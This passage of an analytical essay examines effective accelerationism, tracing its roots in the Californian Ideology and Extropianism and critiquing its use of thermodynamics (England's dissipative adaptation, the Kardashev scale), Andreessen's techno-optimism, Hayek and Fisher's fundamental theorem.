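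Dyson and her co-authors had a good counterexample in the personal computer, which spread without any political coalition to plan or subsidize it. Barbrook and Cameron partly agreed, but they credited hobbyists who had built cheap machines for themselves and shared their work freely. They concluded that the industry had always been a mixed economy. The history supports that conclusion, but it doesn't show who should govern a technology once it exists, because a state that funds research well can still regulate badly.

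Richard Barbrook and Andy Cameron's own model was Minitel, an online service that the French state launched in 1981 by giving away terminals. Millions of people used it. "The Californian Ideology" admitted in 1995 that Minitel's technology was already out of date, and France shut the service down in 2012, long after the internet had overtaken it.

The essay annoyed its targets. One reply, quoted in a reference article also titled *The Californian Ideology*, accused the essay of "a profound ignorance of economics". Gary Kamiya of Salon accepted its main points but found it ludicrous to link high-tech libertarianism with a revival of racism. Marc Andreessen eventually took the label as a compliment. *Thirty Years On, the Californian Ideology is Alive and Well* (Schneider, 2025) quotes him as saying the ideology "was real and correct".

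### What e/acc kept and what it changed

E/acc kept the economic argument almost unchanged. Max More's case against experts reappears in *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* as a case against regulators. The comparison of markets with living things is just as old. Barbrook and Cameron had already noted that *Wired*'s executive editor equated the market's invisible hand with Darwinian evolution.

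E/acc's attitude to the physical world is new. Dyson and her co-authors announced "the overthrow of matter" and looked forward to a society beyond the materialist's obsession with energy, whereas Verdon ranks civilizations by their use of energy. The change probably has something to do with AI, which needs enormous numbers of chips and power stations, and with Verdon's own company, which designs hardware.

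The bigger change from Extropianism to e/acc concerns the importance of particular people. More wanted them to live longer, become cleverer and perhaps move their personalities into machines. "It's not our children and grandchildren Extropians are worried about," he told the Ottawa Citizen. "It's ourselves." E/acc's founders instead value the growth of intelligence in whatever form it takes.

The *Notes* describe this difference badly. They claim that e/acc has no special loyalty to biological life "in contrast to transhumanism", the wider movement for enhancing humans through technology to which the Extropians belonged. Torres objected in Truthdig that most transhumanists have no such loyalty either, and More's hopes for uploading support this. More wanted the person to survive the change. If machines replaced everyone now alive, his project would have failed, while the founders of e/acc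 could still count the outcome a success if consciousness kept spreading. The two positions overlap somewhat, since More also wrote about carrying evolution to new peaks, and plenty of e/acc supporters presumably just want longer lives and better machines.

More would have disliked the word "faith" in the *Notes*, which describe e/acc as "having faith in the dynamical adaptation process", meaning the process by which societies and markets adjust. He held that faith makes people passive, because they wait for God, the state or some other outside force to rescue them. E/acc's founders are hardly passive, but they trust a process outside anyone's control in a way he had warned against.

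### One mailing list, two camps, and the TESCREAL label

Some of the people e/acc mocks share its Extropian roots. Eliezer Yudkowsky and the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose later work made existential risk an academic subject, both posted to the Extropians' email list in the 1990s. Yudkowsky was in effect an accelerationist then. He co-founded his institute in 2000 to bring about superhuman AI sooner, and only later concluded that such an AI would probably kill everyone.

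Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres, a former longtermist, put both camps under one label, TESCREAL. The letters stand for transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism (the expectation of superhuman intelligence fairly soon), cosmism (a close relative of Extropianism), rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism, which gives great weight to the far future. In a 2024 paper, which Gebru's research institute summarizes on a page called *The TESCREAL Bundle*, they argue that the drive to build AGI is rooted in Anglo-American eugenics and that racist and ableist attitudes persist in the movement behind it.

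The acronym TESCREAL has no letter for e/acc, but in Truthdig Torres calls e/acc a variant of the bundle and its quarrel with longtermists a "family dispute". On a map of ideologies five feet across, Torres would put the two about an inch apart, and both three feet from researchers who study the harm AI does now. E/acc supporters and longtermists both want a civilization that spreads through space and uses far more energy, and both accept that its inhabitants may not be biological. Andreessen again adopted a critic's label, and Torres (2023), in *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares*, reports that for a while his Twitter profile included the word "TESCREAList".

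One objection to the TESCREAL label is that it groups together people who are trying to defeat each other. Brennan's *The “TESCREAL” Bungle* notes that Yudkowsky wants to halt AI research indefinitely, while Andreessen thinks people who delay it are responsible for deaths. Brennan grants that the two share assumptions most outsiders would find odd, such as that minds descended from ours should spread across the stars. Brennan suggests that a medieval peasant would likewise notice how much Republicans and Democrats have in common. But Torres tends to write as if anyone who holds one of these beliefs holds them all, whereas many effective altruists worry about AI without wanting to become posthuman.

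Critics still use the label against AI safety. *Whose Safety?* (2026) answers part of the objection by arguing that fear of an AI apocalypse has driven believers to build AGI first instead of deterring them. That is a fair description of some laboratory founders but not of Yudkowsky.

The eugenics charge is harder to judge. Max More rejected all state coercion, which separates him from the eugenicists who sterilized people by force. But he and e/acc could still be ranking beings by intelligence, which is closer to what Gebru and Torres mean.

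*Tracing the Techno-Supremacy Doctrine* (2025) groups these ideas more carefully. It treats e/acc and transhumanism as expressions of a belief that technology solves problems better than anything else does, but it allows that longtermism can either support that belief or supply reasons to resist it. TESCREAL is useful for tracing shared origins, since these people read the same books and argued on the same email list, but it is a poor guide to what they want governments to do about AI. Yudkowsky and Torres have both called for a moratorium, which puts Yudkowsky closer to Torres on this question than to anyone in e/acc.

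## The argument from thermodynamics

Max More's "extropy" was a metaphor. Jezos and Bayeslord wanted something firmer for e/acc, and Verdon, the physicist behind the Jezos account, had the training to look for it. They presented *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* as a "physics-first" account of the movement. The text is a long run of unnumbered points, but the core of the argument has four steps:

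1. Life arose through dissipative adaptation, a hypothesis of the physicist Jeremy England. In the founders' version, matter rearranges itself to draw energy from its surroundings and uses that energy to preserve and copy itself.
2. The universe "exponentially favors" futures in which matter captures more free energy and converts it into more entropy.
3. Evolution is a special case of this principle, intelligence is a faster form of it, and firms, states and civilizations extend it to larger scales.
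4. People should therefore follow the "will of the universe" and help civilization grow faster.

The list starts with molecules and ends with an instruction to people, so a lot has to go right on the way.

### Entropy and the Crooks relation

Entropy measures how many microscopic arrangements of a system match what an observer can see. Air spreads through a room because its molecules have vastly more ways to be spread out than to be gathered in one corner. Under the second law of thermodynamics, the entropy of an isolated system tends to rise. Free energy is the part of a system's energy that can do work, like the energy stored in a battery. When a system uses free energy, some of it usually turns into heat, which raises the entropy of the surroundings. Physicists call this dissipation.

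The second law is statistical, so very small systems sometimes run backward. In 1999 the physicist Gavin Crooks worked out how often. Suppose an experimenter pulls a folded molecule open with a tiny spring, then runs the same motion in reverse and lets it fold up again. Crooks showed that

P_F(W) / P_R(−W) = exp[(W − ΔF) / kT]

Here W is the work the experimenter puts in, and P_F(W) is the probability that pulling the molecule open takes that much work. P_R(−W) is the probability that the reversed motion gives the same amount back. ΔF is the difference in free energy between the open and the folded molecule. T is the absolute temperature of the surroundings, and k is Boltzmann's constant, which converts temperature into energy. At room temperature kT is about 4 × 10⁻²¹ joules, roughly the energy of one molecule's random thermal motion.

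The quantity W − ΔF is the wasted work. If the experimenter wastes nothing, the two probabilities are equal, and a film of the experiment would look just as plausible backward. If the waste is 10 kT, the forward version is about 22,000 times more likely. A billiard ball that rolls to a stop wastes roughly 10¹⁹ kT on friction, so nobody ever sees the heat in the felt push the ball back. Averaging the relation over all values of W gives an equality that Christopher Jarzynski had published in 1997, which implies that the average work can never be less than ΔF.

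None of this is controversial, but the Crooks relation compares a process with its reversal. A process that dissipates a lot of energy is very hard to undo, but that doesn't make it likely to happen. Library fires, for example, are rare even though they dissipate an enormous amount of energy and can't be reversed.

### The minimum cost of a copy

England (2013), in *Statistical physics of self-replication*, applied this kind of reasoning to things that copy themselves. He compared a system that holds one replicator, plus the raw materials for another, with the same system after the copying. In a short time τ, the replicator makes a copy with probability gτ, where g is its growth rate. In the same time, the new copy falls back into exactly the materials it came from with probability δτ, where δ is the decay rate. When England took the ratio of the two probabilities, τ canceled out, and he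 got a lower limit on the total entropy that one act of copying produces:

ΔS_total ≥ k ln(g/δ)

Suppose a microbe copies itself a million times faster than its copies decay, so that g/δ is 10⁶. The natural logarithm of a million is about 13.8, so each replication must produce at least 13.8k of entropy. If all of that entropy leaves as heat at room temperature, the heat is about 6 × 10⁻²⁰ joules. A cell dissipates more than that when it splits one molecule of ATP, its usual fuel.

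Two microbes can have the same g and the same δ even if one produces 14k of entropy per copy and the other produces 14,000k. Both satisfy the limit, and their populations grow at the same rate, because that rate depends on g − δ and not on the heat. If food runs short, the microbe that produces less entropy will probably win, since it can make far more copies from the same amount of food. England's formula implies that anything that multiplies faster than it decays must dissipate at least a minimum amount, but not that dissipating more gives it an advantage.

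England's own examples are about thrift. In the preprint, also titled *Statistical Physics of Self-Replication* (England, 2012), he considered an RNA molecule that doubles in an hour and survives for about four years. It must give off at least 7 kilocalories of heat per mole, and the reaction that builds it supplies about 10. DNA is much more durable, lasting some 30 million years by his figures, which raises the minimum to 16 kilocalories. That reaction could not pay for it, so DNA could not copy itself that way at that speed. He also estimated that an *E. coli* bacterium gives off less than three times the minimum heat for its growth rate, and he thought this remarkably efficient. (The figures in the published version put the ratio nearer five.)

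Even as a lower bound, the formula may be less informative than people assumed. Kolchinsky (2024), in *Thermodynamic dissipation does not bound replicator growth and decay rates*, points out that "decay" in the formula means turning back into the original ingredients. A dead bacterium breaks down into waste rather than back into sugar and oxygen, and it does so by a separate process that has no fixed relation to how the bacterium was built. Kolchinsky put the observed death rate of *E. coli*, about 5 in 10,000 per generation, into the formula and got a minimum entropy production of 7.6k. England's estimate of the entropy the bacterium produces is 3.3 × 10¹¹k, more than 40 billion times as much.

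Kolchinsky also argues that the situation England described is impossible. Thermodynamics favors copying over "uncopying" exactly as strongly as it favors spontaneous formation over spontaneous decay. If replicators mostly fell apart into their ingredients spontaneously, they would also mostly form from them spontaneously, so they wouldn't be replicating. He accepts the theory of small systems that England used and objects only to this application of it. His objection has little effect on e/acc's argument, which needs a principle that favors dissipation. A minimum amount of dissipation for replication would not be such a principle even if England were right.

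### *Statistical Physics of Adaptation*

The idea that nature favors dissipation comes from England's next step. Perunov, Marsland and England (2014), in *Statistical Physics of Adaptation*, did what the Crooks relation alone does not do, and compared two different futures. They imagined a collection of particles in contact with surroundings at a steady temperature, while an outside force keeps doing work on it, as sunlight or regular shaking might. The system could end up in state A or in state B. The logarithm of the odds is a sum of four terms:

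ln(P_A/P_B) = Δ ln Ω + ln(R_A/R_B) + ΔΨ − ΔΦ

- Ω counts the microscopic arrangements that belong to each state. Other things equal, the messier state is likelier.
- R is the probability that the system goes back to where it started. A state that is easy to leave in that direction is also easy to reach, so this term measures the barriers in the way.
- Ψ is the average heat, in units of kT, that the system gives off on its way to the state.
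- Φ measures how much that heat varies from one occasion to the next, and it counts against the state.

If A and B match on everything else, each extra kT of heat released on the way to A multiplies A's odds by about 2.7, which is the source of the word "exponentially" in the *Notes*.

A toy example in the paper shows why. A particle sits in the middle of three dips in a row, with equal barriers on both sides, so it is as likely to hop left as right. Then an outside force moves the left barrier and the left dip up and down together. When the barrier is low enough for the particle to cross easily, the dip beyond it is low too, so the particle drops in, gives off heat and then faces a full-sized barrier to getting back. If the barriers are 10 kT high, a hop to the left is about 148 times more likely than a hop to the right when the left barrier is lowest, and about 27 times more likely over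 a whole cycle. The outside force has driven the particle in one direction, and the heat given off is evidence of this.

Larger systems can respond to a force in a similar way. A swing absorbs more energy from pushes that match its natural rhythm, and some arrangements of matter likewise absorb more energy from the particular force driving them. England and his colleagues suggest that driven matter will tend to pass through such arrangements and may get stuck in one, a process called dissipative adaptation. The matter would then look adapted to its environment even though it had no parents or genes.

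The hypothesis is more limited than the version in the *Notes*. Perunov and colleagues do not predict that a system will follow the path of greatest average dissipation, because the other three terms in their equation can outweigh it. A lot of heat also comes from what they call futile cycles, in which a system absorbs energy and returns to where it began. The heat in their equation is only the heat released while a structure forms, regardless of what the structure consumes afterwards. Their candidates for the effect include sand dunes and snowflakes as well as living things. They do say that the thermodynamic account and Darwin's become the same where matter copies itself, which gives the founders some support for treating evolution as a special case. But it also means that the thermodynamic account adds little to natural selection for a biologist trying to predict which organism will win.

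### How well the hypothesis has held up

The mathematics looks sound. *Biology and Nonequilibrium* (2015) rederived England's central relation from deterministic rather than random dynamics. *Statistical Physics of Adaptation* reported a simulated chemical mixture that tuned itself to the frequency of the force driving it. The paper compared this result with experiments in which silver nanorods assembled under colored light and came to match the light's frequency.

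Later work has mostly tested the idea in very simple quantum systems. *Quantum dissipative adaptation* (2021) studied a system with two stable states and a higher one between them, and found that it settled into the state with the greatest history of absorbing and dissipating work. *Dissipative adaptation in a driven spin-boson model within the path-integral formalism* (Goettems, Afonso and colleagues, 2026) removed the higher state and let a particle tunnel directly between two dips. The paper again found a link between the particle's chance of crossing and the work it absorbs, but only for part of that work. The rest raised and lowered the dips.

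Two details in that 2026 paper fit poorly with the *Notes*. In the earlier quantum model, which works at absolute zero, the chance of reaching the favored state rises in proportion to the absorbed work, not exponentially. Goettems and colleagues also describe adapted structures as especially good at either absorbing work from their surroundings or avoiding it, and a structure that survives by taking in as little energy as possible is close to the opposite of what e/acc's proponents have in mind.

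A reader's comment on the LessWrong essay *The predictive power of dissipative adaptation* quotes a 2015 paper in which England cautioned that his own proposal should by then seem "too simple an idea to be true", since the reality is more complicated. Physicists also disagree about how much of his work is new. *Thermodynamics and the Origin of Life* (2022) mentions that some consider his generalized second law unnecessary, because the older method of tracking entropy into and out of an open system already suffices.

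Dissipative adaptation is a respectable hypothesis with support from small models and a few experiments, but the *Notes* present it as the known origin of life. They state that "Life emerged from" this process, which is much more than England had shown, because a particle hopping between two dips is far simpler than a cell.

### From a shaken system to the universe

*The predictive power of dissipative adaptation* accepts England's derivation and examines what it can be used to predict. Its main objection is that England's equation applies to systems driven by an outside force, and as far as anyone knows, nothing outside the universe is doing work on it. The universe as a whole only uses up the free energy it has. The equation that e/acc uses to support the "will of the universe" therefore doesn't apply to the universe as a whole.

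It does apply to smaller things, such as a tree in sunlight. The tree catches light, stores some of the energy as sugar and eventually gives nearly all of it off as heat. Without the tree, the light would hit the soil and become heat anyway, so the tree gains no advantage from dissipation. The same is roughly true of the whole Earth. Mercury is lifeless and smaller than Earth, but it is so much closer to the Sun that it receives about as much sunlight in total. The essay slightly overstates this, since forests absorb more light than sand, so life does change the total a little. People use about 2 × 10¹³ watts, and the Earth absorbs about 6,000 times as much from the Sun, so even if nature favored producing entropy, civilization would contribute very little.

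Dropping a stock of nutrients into a black hole would produce much more entropy than feeding it to bacteria, however long the bacteria multiplied. According to one published estimate cited in the essay, black holes hold far more entropy than all the stars together, and only the horizon of the observable universe holds more.

An e/acc supporter would answer that nobody wants entropy for its own sake, and that the point is life and intelligence. That is fair, and the *Notes* partly say it. They first describe the universe as favoring the conversion of free energy into entropy, but in the passage on the "will of the universe", civilizations convert free energy into *utility*. The founders' argument needs this change of word, but the physics they cite deals with entropy and heat and has no term for usefulness.

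Thermodynamics is even less informative about speed. It determines which way a process can go and how much work it can yield, but the rate depends on the barriers in the way. At ordinary pressure, diamond is less stable than graphite, but it changes so slowly that a diamond ring will far outlast its owner. Chemists use catalysts to speed up reactions, but sometimes they want a slower reaction because a fast release of energy can cause an explosion. England's equation has a separate term for barriers and doesn't predict that they will fall. Acceleration is a claim about rates, so the laws e/acc appeals to can't answer most of its questions.

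The laws of thermodynamics don't give a reason to prefer one policy over another either. A six-month pause in AI research would break no law of physics, and the people enforcing it would raise the entropy of their surroundings like everyone else. Regulators are also products of evolution, and the founders themselves describe states, like firms, as "meta-organisms". So if the universe has a will, regulation expresses it as much as a startup does.

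### Climbing the Kardashev scale

In practice e/acc needs a goal that somebody can measure, and Verdon's is to climb the Kardashev scale, which the Soviet astronomer Nikolai Kardashev proposed in 1964. In his scheme a Type I civilization uses energy on the scale of a planet, Type II uses the output of a star, and Type III uses that of a galaxy. Carl Sagan later filled in the gaps with a formula:

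K = (log₁₀ P − 6) / 10

P is the power in watts, so Type I corresponds to 10¹⁶ watts, and each later type to ten billion times the power of the one before. Humanity uses 2 × 10¹³ watts, whose logarithm is about 13.3, so K = 0.73.

Because the scale is logarithmic, the remaining 0.27 to Type I represents a 500-fold increase in power. If energy use grew by 3 percent a year, humanity would reach Type I in about 210 years, or about 314 at 2 percent. Type II would take another 780 years at the faster rate.

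Waste heat is an obstacle along the way. Producing 10¹⁶ watts on Earth from fusion or fission would release about 20 watts of heat per square meter of the planet's surface, compared with a warming effect of roughly 4 watts per square meter from doubling the carbon dioxide in the atmosphere. Solar panels would mostly avoid the problem because they use energy that already reaches Earth. The *Notes* propose leaving Earth instead, since "most free energy lies outwards".

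The Kardashev goal also provides only limited support for speed. If civilization reached Type I and stayed there for a million years, a ten-year pause today would reduce its total energy use by about 0.001 percent. Anyone who cared only about that total should accept the pause if it cut the risk of permanent collapse by even slightly more than 0.001 percentage points. Verdon could reply that pauses tend to become permanent, or that an asteroid or a war could more easily destroy a stagnant civilization. Those are serious replies, but they are arguments about politics and risk that have to be weighed against the dangers of AI, and the Kardashev scale provides no way to do that.

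### From "is" to "ought"

Even a perfect physical theory would not establish the argument's last step, from how things are to what people should do. The eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume noticed that writers on morals would describe how things are and then, without explanation, start saying how they ought to be. Facts alone cannot yield a conclusion about what people should do. The argument also needs at least one claim about what is good or worth wanting. One reader of the *Notes* gave the example of a doctor who says the universe wants a patient's nutrients back and so declines to treat her cancer.

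*The predictive power of dissipative adaptation* adds a variant: nature had a strong tendency to kill infants, and people rightly resisted it. If people can choose whether to go along with a tendency, it can't be a law like gravity, because someone who falls out of an airplane can't choose whether to keep falling. Land and swarthy had the same problem.

Supporters have a few responses, and the most interesting treats the physics as a forecast. In a Twitter thread, one supporter argued roughly that people get their values from their culture, and that cultures compete, with those that help their members grow in number and power outlasting the others. In the long run, then, the surviving values will be the ones that favor growth, and "what ought to be" will converge on "what is probable". The supporter cheerfully admitted to muddling the two meanings on purpose.

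This claim has some merit, since societies that refused new technology have often lost to societies that adopted it. A country that banned electricity, for example, would have little influence on the next century. But the evidence for the claim would have to come from history rather than thermodynamics. A society's success also doesn't show that it deserves support. Slaveholding empires did well for thousands of years, but correctly predicting that slavery would last another few centuries would not have given an ancient Roman a reason to favor it.

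The forecast is also a poor guide to AI. A culture survives by growing only if the growth doesn't kill it, and e/acc and its opponents disagree about whether advanced AI would. If Yudkowsky is right, the culture that builds it fastest will be the least fit. The essay on LessWrong adds that the best replicator might be a mindless machine that makes paperclips. To use the forecast against the doomers, an e/acc supporter first has to show that they are wrong about the danger, and thermodynamics doesn't help show this.

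A second reply is to supply the missing claim. Someone could say that life and intelligence are good, that more of them is better, and that both need free energy to exist. The argument then works much better, and many people would accept something like its first premise. It gives a decent reason to want abundant energy and perhaps to settle other planets. But it now depends on a moral premise, which is open to the usual objections. An effective altruist can ask why the amount of intelligence should matter more than whether anyone is happy, and Verdon's complaint about shrimp and TikTok is his attempt to answer this. That disagreement is about ethics, where a physicist has no special authority.

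Verdon has not given up on the physics. In July 2026, the theoretical physicist Stephen Hsu interviewed him for Manifold's *Beff Jezos and Effective Accelerationism*, and the chapter on e/acc's "Physics Framework" takes up about 23 minutes of the roughly 90-minute interview. It's easy to see why the physics would appeal to engineers, who trust equations more than moral philosophy, and to a founder whose company, Extropic, designs chips around thermal noise. Some critics hear worship in phrases like "will of the universe". A milder explanation is that Verdon and Bayeslord already believed in growth and free markets, and looked for the most authoritative science they could find to support those beliefs.

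## The techno-capital machine

E/acc's economic argument for leaving technology alone doesn't depend on the movement's claims about physics. It starts from techno-capital, the idea that markets and technology form one self-reinforcing process. Profit pays for better technology, which brings in more profit, as in the circuit Land described. E/acc's founders add that this process serves civilization and works best when nobody tries to steer it.

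In *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, Jezos and Bayeslord call firms, states and other groups "meta-organisms", because many people acting together form a larger whole. They call civilization a "meta-meta-organism". Firms compete for resources, which mostly go to those that are useful to civilization. The founders are referring to this constant sorting when they call capitalism a form of intelligence.

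Proponents of e/acc think that even with better information, regulators would still use models too simple for a chaotic system. Even under total surveillance, officials would have to reduce what they saw to a model that a human could understand. Information also degrades as it moves up a hierarchy.

But if the economy is too chaotic for anyone to foresee the effects of a regulation, nobody can foresee the effects of a new technology either. The founders would answer that markets can work without foresight because they correct mistakes as they go. That is often true, but only when the mistakes can be corrected, and it works best when the people who make them also bear the consequences.

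### Falling prices and endless wants

The best-known statement of the idea is Marc Andreessen's *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023). Andreessen co-founded the browser company Netscape and later the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, known as a16z. He argues that growth has only three sources: more people, more natural resources and better technology. He expects populations to shrink and resources to run into limits, so lasting growth has to come from technology. His "techno-capital machine" is a loop:

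1. People and firms specialize in what they do relatively well and trade for the rest.
2. Specialization and better technology lower prices.
3. Buyers have money left over.
4. They spend it on new things, because human wants are endless.
5. Entrepreneurs put people and machines to work making those things, and the loop starts again.

A family whose electricity bill falls from $200 to $100 a month has another $100 to spend, perhaps on music lessons it couldn't afford before. History supports much of this. Farm machinery made food cheap, and many descendants of farm workers now do jobs that nobody had imagined.

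The last step of the loop is the weakest. Endless wants mean that there will always be something to make, but people may not be the ones making it. Andreessen relies on comparative advantage, the economist David Ricardo's idea that even someone who is best at everything gains by buying most things from others. He says this guarantees high employment at any level of technology, but it doesn't guarantee high wages. If a machine could do a bookkeeper's work for a dollar a day, and firms could build as many machines as they liked, nobody would pay a bookkeeper much more than that. Andreessen cites 300 years in which technology raised wages. Over those centuries, machines took over some tasks but employers still needed people for the others, and nothing in the loop shows that this will continue.

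He describes a similar loop between intelligence and energy, and wants to drive both "to infinity". He would raise everyone to the energy use of rich countries, then multiply that by a thousand. Even a thousandfold increase in today's total would take humanity past Type I on the Kardashev scale, and waste heat from the fission and fusion plants he favors would become a problem well before that.

### Enemies, patron saints and critics

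Andreessen also lists his enemies, which he says are bad ideas, not bad people. They include stagnation, socialism, central planning, bureaucracy, monopolies, regulatory capture and the "ivory tower". He says a "mass demoralization campaign" has run for six decades under names such as "existential risk", "sustainability", "tech ethics" and "risk management". He is especially angry about the precautionary principle, which he says was invented to stop nuclear power. Historians usually trace it to West German clean-air policy in the early 1970s.

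In place of footnotes, Andreessen lists 56 "patron saints", beginning with the accounts of Jezos and Bayeslord. Most are economists, inventors and writers, but the list also includes Andy Warhol and John Galt, the hero of an Ayn Rand novel. Andreessen credits Land, who is also on the list, with the term "techno-capital machine". Another saint, the Italian poet Filippo Tommaso Marinetti, founded Futurism and later co-wrote the Fascist Manifesto. In 1909 Marinetti called for poetry to be a violent assault on unknown forces. Andreessen repeats the passage with "technology" in place of "poetry" and attributes it only to "a manifesto of a different time and place". Borrowing the passage doesn't make him a fascist, and he praises liberal democracies elsewhere in the text, but it is still a strange choice for someone who says his philosophy isn't political.

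In *Marc Andreessen’s ‘Techno-Optimist Manifesto’ is both political and utopian, despite his denials*, Meyer (2023) shared Andreessen's wish for abundance and granted that a few people reject AI outright. But he objected that Andreessen also attacks everyone between those people and the techno-optimists. Meyer argued that risk management and tech ethics can help a society choose its route to abundance, and that supporting them doesn't mean opposing technology.

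Other reviewers were harsher. Gizmodo called the manifesto "a big apology for unrestrained capitalism", and Techdirt's *Effective Accelerationism Is Just Technological Authoritarianism With A Smile* accused Andreessen of an authoritarian impulse. Munger (2023), in *Accelerationism is Terrorism*, considered the text too stupid to engage with but still responded to parts of it. Munger used "terrorism" much more loosely than usual, to mean a pace of change that destroys people's continuity with their past.

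The manifesto had admirers too, including the chief executives of Shopify and Coinbase. The statistician Nate Silver counted about 108 claims in it and agreed with 84 percent of them. Andreessen's firm, a16z, still promotes it. On 1 January 2026 the firm reposted *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto with Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz* (2023), a podcast episode in which its two founders discuss the text.

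### Hayek and dispersed knowledge

Andreessen's most important source is the economist Friedrich Hayek. In 1945 Hayek argued that the knowledge an economy needs exists only in scattered pieces. A shopkeeper knows which customers pay late, and a foreman knows which machine is about to break. Much of this knowledge would be out of date before anyone could report it to a ministry. Prices let people act on each other's knowledge without collecting it. If a tin mine closes, for example, the price of tin rises, and manufacturers use less of it without having to know why the price rose.

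Andreessen turns this into a claim that the center "knows nothing" and that central planning must fail. Munger answers with an image from the economist Herbert Simon, in which a visitor from Mars looks at the Earth through a telescope that shows firms as green areas and market transactions as red lines between them. Most of the picture is green, because most people work inside organizations, where managers direct them. No large company could function if the center always knew nothing.

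A follower of Hayek could reply that companies buy and sell at market prices, and that if their managers plan badly, competitors take their customers. That is a good reply, but it is narrower than Andreessen's claim. Anyone who makes it accepts that people can plan on a huge scale, provided that something can show them they were wrong and make them stop.

### Fisher's theorem

Jezos and Bayeslord also use evolutionary biology to argue against control. They base their complaint that heavy regulation reduces variety on the "fundamental theorem of natural selection", which the statistician and biologist R. A. Fisher published in 1930. In the version in the *Notes*, the average fitness of a population changes at a rate proportional to the variance in fitness.

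Fitness here can mean the number of offspring an individual leaves in the next generation. Variance is the average squared distance from the mean. Ahmed, Goodgold and Kothari (2025), in *Cumulants, Moments and Selection*, show that over one generation

rise in mean fitness = variance in fitness / mean fitness

Suppose half of a population has fitness 1.0 and the other half 1.2. The mean is 1.1 and each half is 0.1 away from it, so the variance is 0.01. The formula gives a rise in mean fitness of 0.01/1.1, or about 0.009. Counting offspring gives the same answer. For every 100 offspring of the weaker type there are 120 of the fitter one, so the fitter type now makes up 54.5 percent of the population and the mean is 1.109. The founders have in mind the effect of greater variance. If the two fitnesses were 0.9 and 1.3, the mean would still be 1.1, but the variance would be 0.04 and the rise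 four times as large.

Selection also uses up variance. After 20 generations in the original example, the fitter type makes up about 97 percent of the population and the variance has fallen to a tenth of its initial value. By then improvement has nearly stopped, and it can't continue for long unless something supplies new types.

The theorem also leaves out part of the change in mean fitness. *The Fundamental Theorem of Natural Selection* (Baez, 2021) splits this change into the part that comes from fitter types becoming more common, which always equals the variance in fitness, and the part that comes from changes in the fitness of each type. The theorem omits the second part, which is zero only in special cases, such as when those fitnesses are constant. Baez concludes that variance causes change but not necessarily progress.

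*A simple completion of Fisher's fundamental theorem of natural selection* (Grafen, 2020) explains that Fisher thought his theorem worthy of comparison with the second law of thermodynamics, but ten pages later subtracted terms for a worsening environment and for crowding. *Host–parasite coevolution* quotes him as saying he suspected that the evolution of other species worsens an organism's environment more than the climate does. Similarly, if every firm in an industry doubles its advertising, they may all end up where they started, but with higher costs.

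*Biological Evolution and Statistical Physics* adds that the theorem assumes an infinitely large population without mutations, and that its assumptions generally do not hold. Innovation is the economic counterpart of mutation, so the theorem leaves out the process e/acc's founders most want to encourage.

### From genes to firms

Economists applied Fisher's idea to business long before e/acc. Metcalfe's *Competition, Fisher's Principle and Increasing Returns in the Selection Process* (1994) used it in a formal model of competing firms. In such a model, a firm's fitness is roughly its growth rate, and fitter firms gradually take over the market.

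The evidence that real markets work this way is weaker than one might expect. In *Productivity, market selection, and corporate growth*, Dosi, Moschella and colleagues (2015) studied manufacturing in France, Germany, Britain and the United States and found only a weak relationship between how productive firms were and how much they grew. Industries became more productive mainly because existing firms learned to do better, and less because customers moved to more productive ones.

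A Canadian study fits the founders' argument less well. In *Productivity dispersion and firm growth in Canada*, Yang, Cozzarin and Heinrich (2025) used corporate tax records and found that firms of middling productivity grew fastest. A 1 percent increase in the spread of productivity was associated with industry growth about 0.06 percentage points lower. This shows that a wider spread of productivity among firms need not mean faster growth. It doesn't show that variety makes industries less inventive, because the study measured growth in fixed assets, such as buildings and machines.

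The step from firms to regulation is even looser. Fisher's variance is variance in fitness, whereas the *Notes* recommend variance "in all variables". Bad experiments also add variance. Suppose a third type, with a fitness of only 0.2, joins the two in the example in equal numbers. Variance rises from 0.01 to about 0.19, but mean fitness falls from 1.1 to 0.8. In the next generation, mean fitness rises by 0.23 to 1.03, which is still below the original 1.1.

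Regulation doesn't always reduce variety. An emissions limit rules out one way of running a factory and may prompt people to invent several others. A country that regulates a technology strictly while its neighbors don't is the kind of experiment that Jezos and Bayeslord welcome when they imagine competing small states.

### Where variety does not help

Even in a market that selects strongly, the practices that spread are those that make firms grow, and these may not be good for people. A factory that dumps its waste in a river has lower costs than one that treats it, so it can charge less and win customers. The pollution harms people downstream, which economists call an external cost. Dumping spreads faster when firms vary more in how much they dump.

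Some of the people Andreessen admires have made this point. William Nordhaus, one of his "patron saints", won a Nobel prize for work on the economics of climate change and has long argued for a carbon tax. Nicholas Stern, whom Andreessen quotes in praise of markets, called climate change the greatest market failure the world has seen. Andreessen answers that Americans emit less carbon per person than they did a century ago. But warming depends on total emissions, and the American total is much higher, partly because the population has roughly tripled.

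A population in which one type ends up with 97 percent also looks a lot like a monopoly, which Andreessen says markets prevent. In real markets, new firms can enter and break up such a position, though they struggle where customers mainly want to be on the network everyone else uses. An antitrust authority that blocks a merger keeps two firms instead of one, so e/acc's concern for variance gives it a reason to support such intervention.

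Markets also fund too little research. Andreessen cites Nordhaus's estimate that innovators keep about 2 percent of the value they create as evidence that innovation is philanthropic. But if a project costs $10 million and would be worth $100 million to society, an inventor who keeps 2 percent gets back $2 million and loses $8 million, and so has a financial reason not to pursue it. This gap between private and social returns is a standard argument for public funding.

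Andreessen allows for public funding, and counts basic research among the things that the wealth markets create should pay for. He also says Richard Nixon was right to call for 1,000 nuclear power plants by 2000, which is the kind of target a central planner would set.

The hardest cases for e/acc are harms that nobody can undo. Variety helps because most failures are local. When a restaurant fails, its owner loses money and other restaurants learn from the mistake. But if each laboratory working on a certain virus had a 1 percent chance of releasing it, and nobody could contain it afterwards, ten independent laboratories would create a risk of almost 10 percent, and a hundred would create a risk of 63 percent. The extra laboratories might find a vaccine sooner, which could be worth some risk. But selection can't correct a release after it happens, and Fisher's theorem can't be used to work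 out how many laboratories to have.

### Government failure

Supporters of e/acc can fairly answer most of these objections by pointing out that governments fail too. A regulator who wants to tax pollution has to estimate the damage, and may get it badly wrong. A company that keeps making mistakes eventually runs out of money, whereas an agency that writes bad rules usually keeps its budget. Established firms lobby for rules that their smaller rivals can't afford to follow. Officials also get more blame for harm they allowed than for benefits they prevented. Nuclear power is Andreessen's best example. Where public fear and regulation kept reactors from opening, coal plants often ran instead, and their smoke killed people.

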